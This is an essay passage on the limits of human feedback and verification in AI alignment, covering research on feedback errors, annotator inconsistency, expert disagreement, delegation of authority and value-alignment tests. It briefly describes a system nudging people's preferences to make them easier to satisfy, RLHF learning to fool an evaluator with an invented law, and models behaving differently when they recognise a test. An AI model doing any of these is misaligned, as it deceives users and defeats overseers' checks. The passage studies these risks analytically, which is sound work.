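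The chatbot also needs an assumption about its own influence on people. If it nags her until she agrees to share the address, her consent could mean that she wants to share it or that the chatbot wore her down. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that assigns even a small probability to the first reading can have a reason to change people's behaviour, if the new wishes are much easier to satisfy than the old ones.

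This may not take much human time. The proof applies to a learner that starts with only a bias towards simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's irrationality and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A pretrained model has been trained on millions of such judgements and can probably infer that an answer someone gives when tired deserves less weight. Somebody still has to decide that the model should rely on these judgements, and on whose, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. Observing behaviour can't replace that human decision, but designers can make it once for all users.

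### When people can't judge the result

An alert evaluator can still give misleading feedback if she is wrong about what the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the learner interpret her feedback as a judgment of what she believes happened. The evaluators who praised the simulated hand for seeming to grasp an object were right that grasping was good. With an accurate model of what they believed they were seeing, the learner could have learned to grasp from the same labels.

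Suppose the tenant cares about two features of her notice letter. Legal validity is worth 3 points to her and politeness 1 point. She can recognise politeness, but she isn't a lawyer and assumes that a letter is valid if it cites a law.

| Letter | Actual features | True value | Value she perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which cites an invented law | Polite, invalid | 1 | 4 |
| B, which cites nothing | Polite, valid | 4 | 1 |

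Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks A 95% of the time. Ordinary RLHF would learn to invent laws, and more labels would only make it more confident. A learner with an accurate model of how she judges validity would attribute the 3-point gap to validity itself and score B higher from then on.

Lang and Forré prove that this correction can recover the true values if the person's beliefs vary enough across the examples. If the tenant thought every letter was valid, none of her comparisons would show how much she cares about validity. The proof also assumes that someone knows which features matter to her, what she believes about each example and which features it really has. Lang and Forré suggest that a large pretrained model could approximate this information, but they don't test the idea. Without such a model, someone who knows tenancy law would have to spend an hour supplying the information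 for the tenant's minute of judging.

### Agreement among many people

A chatbot with many users has to learn from people who know and believe different things. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much they would have to communicate. In this model, N agents (people and AI systems) exchange messages about M objectives, each of which scores situations from 0 to 1. They stop when, with high probability, any two agents' estimates of each score differ by at most ε. Nayebi's lower bound on the number of bits they need is of order

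M × N² × log(1/ε)

With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to about 66 million bits, up to a constant factor. Suppose the constant is 1 and people supply all the bits through one-minute comparisons that yield 0.36 bits each. That would take about 3 million hours, or 15 working years for each of the 100 agents.

The N² comes from counting pairs of agents. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, proves the bound with an example. Each agent holds a private random number between 0 and 1, and the objective is half the sum of all the numbers. Two agents will disagree about the sum until each has told the other its number fairly precisely, which takes about log₂(1/ε) bits. The proof adds up the bits for every pair, and 100 agents form 4,950 pairs.

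But the same message can serve many pairs. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into 64 equal parts, and let each agent announce to everyone which part its number is in. Each announcement takes 6 bits. Afterwards, any two agents' estimates of the objective differ by less than 0.008, because they use the same figures for everyone but themselves. That is 600 bits per objective, or 600,000 for all 1,000, less than a hundredth of the 66 million. Even if each message could reach only one agent, a coordinator could collect the announcements and send back the total, using about 1,900 bits per objective. This proof therefore doesn't establish the N², and the example supports at most a cost proportional to N. (It may not support even that. If the objective were the average of the numbers, which does run from 0 to 1, 100 agents would agree to within 0.01 before anyone said anything.)

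| Objectives | Agents | Bits if the cost grows with N² | Bits if it grows with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 66 million | 664,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 664,000 | 6,640 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 664,000 | 66,400 |
| 10 | 10 | 6,640 | 664 |

Nayebi recommends reducing the number of objectives or ranking them by priority, which helps in both columns. Replacing 100 people with 10 representatives also helps. But somebody has to choose the ten objectives or the ten representatives, and the other 90 people may not accept what the ten agree on. Precision has less effect, since tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises every figure by only half.

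The bound is also a worst case, so some objectives and beliefs are this hard to agree on, but typical ones may be easier. In the example, one agent's number gives no information about another's, whereas a chatbot can already predict most of what the tenant thinks from what most people think about giving addresses to strangers. On the other hand, the number of messages that Nayebi guarantees will always be enough includes a term of order M³N⁷/(ε²δ²), where δ is the chance of failure. With δ at 10%, that term is about 10²⁹ messages. The theory therefore barely narrows down how many messages are needed in practice.

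Nayebi's agents also share their objectives and differ only in what they know and believe about those objectives. Two flatmates could tell each other everything they know about parties and still disagree about having one. To apply the model to the flatmates, someone has to choose a rule for combining their wishes, such as an average or a vote, and exchanging messages can't determine which rule is fair.

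### Answers without a preference behind them

These calculations all assume that people have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on. People also make up preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

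Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets with ratings out of 100. In PRISM, people rate chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms they rate how harmful a request is. One PRISM annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

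| Comparison | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| PRISM: similar items, same annotator, ratings at least 15 points apart | 20% |
| PluriHarms: similar items, same annotator, ratings at least 15 points apart | 36% |
| PluriHarms: equivalent requests only, ratings more than 30 points apart | 17% |

The 36% overstates the problem because most of those pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating, so the 17% is a better guide. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange inconsistently. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view. Since they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't apply to labels in general.

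In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, so the inconsistency didn't average out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6% of requests. It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the 13-point gap. Nobody has tested whether removing the inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

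Ghafouri and colleagues argue that answers with no preference behind them should be discarded, whereas noisy reports of real preferences still contain some information. They are replying to the objection that a more flexible statistical model could handle both kinds of answer, for example by estimating each annotator's reliability. To tell the two apart, developers have to ask some people the same question twice, or in different words. Repeating one question in ten makes labelling take about 10% longer, but developers might recover that time by dropping trivial prompts such as "Hello".

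Where the tenant has no preference, better teaching can't reveal one, but the chatbot also can't get her wishes wrong. Cases where the question itself creates the preference are harder, because a different wording would have created a different preference, and somebody has to choose the wording.

### Experts with different standards

Experts don't always agree. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session practising with the rating guide and discussing their differences, the psychiatrists scored the replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

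The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies rather than differences between the raters. By a common rule, a value below 0.40 means poor agreement.

| Quality | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
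| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All eight together | 0.269 | 0.525 |

On boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203, where zero is the level expected by chance. Disagreement was greater for replies that might encourage suicide than for replies about ADHD, but only by 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

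In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their scores coherently. The first checked for direct harm before anything else, the second asked whether the reply would lead the person to seek help, and the third emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. The third gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries, because hardly any reminded the user that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The first thought it was enough for a reply to recommend professional help without claiming to be therapy.

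More raters would make the average more reliable. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching 0.75, the usual mark of excellent reliability, would take 9 psychiatrists per reply for all eight qualities together and 32 for boundaries. But Jafari and colleagues point out that the average may match no one's clinical judgement. If one psychiatrist gives a 4 and another a 2 because they disagree about disclaimers, an average of 3 reflects neither view. A one-sentence decision about whether the chatbot must identify itself as an AI would help more than the 29 additional psychiatrists, but someone entitled to make that decision would have to make it.

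The figures probably exaggerate the problem for RLHF. This version of the intraclass correlation counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another, and the most lenient psychiatrist scored replies half a point higher on average than the strictest. This difference cancels out when each rater compares two replies. Strictness can't explain all the disagreement, however, because the psychiatrists also differed in how they related one quality to another. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries were strongly correlated (0.90), while another's were almost unrelated (0.05).

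### Whether a prediction can stand in for a person

If a model could predict each psychiatrist's scores perfectly, the need to ask them would depend on their role. In Coyne's terms, they might extend the designers' judgement, provide evidence or exercise authority. Coyne argues that each role calls for different people, different checks and a different way of combining the answers. The last column of the table adds what each role seems to imply for replacing the person with a prediction.

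| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the answers | How to combine them | Can a prediction replace the person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to answer as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels | Majority, with dissent treated as noise | Yes, if it is accurate |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By their agreement with one another | Majority may be enough | Yes, if it is accurate |
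| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Agreement is not a test | Report the percentages | Yes, as with a good poll |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Agreement is not a test | By a rule that is fair, such as majority vote | No |

In the first three roles, an answer matters for its content, so an equally accurate answer from another source is just as good. On Coyne's account, though, people with authority give designers a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are right. A chatbot that correctly predicts that the tenant would let her brother have the address still doesn't have her permission to share it.

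People can, however, delegate. Coyne notes that people with authority can create roles in which others exercise it at arm's length, as governments do with independent agencies. The tenant could tell the chatbot to act on its best guess about the wording of letters and to ask her before sharing anything private. That would take a minute and cover thousands of later decisions. The delegation is meaningful only if she can find out what the chatbot did on her behalf and withdraw its authority, so she spends some of the time she saves reviewing its decisions.

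It is also unclear how often annotators have authority. Coyne thinks that a single annotator gains none just by being hired. A group can have it if it represents the wider population and the developer consents to be bound by its decisions, a bit like a small legislature. Few labelling projects probably meet either condition, so this objection to using predictions doesn't apply to most labels. It applies to a much smaller number of decisions, such as which trade-offs between values a widely used model should make, and the time people spend on those decisions is part of what makes the result legitimate.

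### A driving test for values

Someone has to check whether the trained system acts on its labels, no matter who supplied them. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for the shortest test that could check this. They compare it to a driving test, which the same examiner can give to any number of candidates. A robot is ε-aligned with a person if, from every starting point, its behaviour earns at most ε less reward than the best possible behaviour, according to that person's reward function.

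The test for the tenant's garden uses the same two comparisons that would have taught the robot the task: the detour against the flowerbed, and the direct walk against one that dawdles. In the test, the robot must supply the answers instead of being given them. Brown and colleagues prove that such tests are exact if the robot always acts in the best way for some reward function, and if that function is a weighted sum of features that the person uses too. The robot's two answers then determine how it will behave throughout the garden.

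In a driving simulator, where the tester couldn't write down the reward function, they first collected preferences and then turned them into a test:

1. A simulated person compares pairs of driving manoeuvres.
2. A program estimates the person's reward weights from the answers.
3. The program drops comparisons where the estimated difference is too small to matter, and any that the others already imply.
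4. A robot passes if it gives the same answers as the person to the comparisons that remain.

One of these tests was right about every robot in the evaluation using six questions, but a person had to answer 100 comparisons from which those six were selected. Because the six can be reused on any number of robots, the human time per robot could become very small. But when Brown and colleagues ran a small pilot with labels from real people, the resulting test was right only 72% of the time.

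Wrong answers in the key may be part of the reason. If each answer has the 16% error rate estimated earlier for Ouyang and colleagues' labelers, a six-question key has a 65% chance of containing at least one mistake. A perfectly aligned robot would be marked wrong on any question with a mistaken answer. Dropping the close calls, as in step 3, should reduce the risk.

Brown and colleagues also prove that two queries can be enough to verify a robot in infinitely many environments at once, as long as these share the same states and reward function. The theorem assumes that the tester knows her own reward function exactly and can build any test environment she likes. It also assumes that each query returns the robot's complete behaviour in that environment, so if there are a million states, one query shows what the robot would do in all of them. Checking the robot against a known reward function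 is still easier than learning the robot's reward function from scratch, which would take more of these queries as the number of states grew.

### Why language models don't meet the conditions

These guarantees depend on extrapolation. The examiner uses a few answers to learn something about the robot's reward function, which determines everything else the robot does. But a language model doesn't reliably act on any single reward function. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well in situations like its training examples but less well in unfamiliar ones, so it would have passed a test made of familiar situations. A model's answers about its preferences may not predict its actions, and the theorems don't cover a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

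The other conditions fail as well. Nobody has a list of features that captures what people value in a letter, let alone one that the model is known to share. The tester can't write down her reward function. She also can't observe all of the model's behaviour, because the possible prompts are unlimited, so she can only try some and read the replies.

Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such trials can establish that a system is perfectly aligned when the tester knows nothing about how it works inside. A system that acts at random might happen to act correctly in every trial. For example, a system that errs in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 random trials.

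As with audits of an AI judge, trials can still put an upper bound on how often the system fails. If it handles 300 random prompts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million prompts without a failure, or 50,000 hours of checking at a minute each. An AI judge could do most of the reading, but people would have to audit the judge too.

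Nayebi similarly concludes from the theory of agreement that samples will always underrepresent rare, high-stakes situations, so overseers should concentrate on them instead of trying to cover everything evenly. For the tenant, 300 prompts in which different people invent reasons to need her address would be a far better test than 300 ordinary requests for letters. An AI could write most of these prompts, but she would have to tell it whom she is hiding from.
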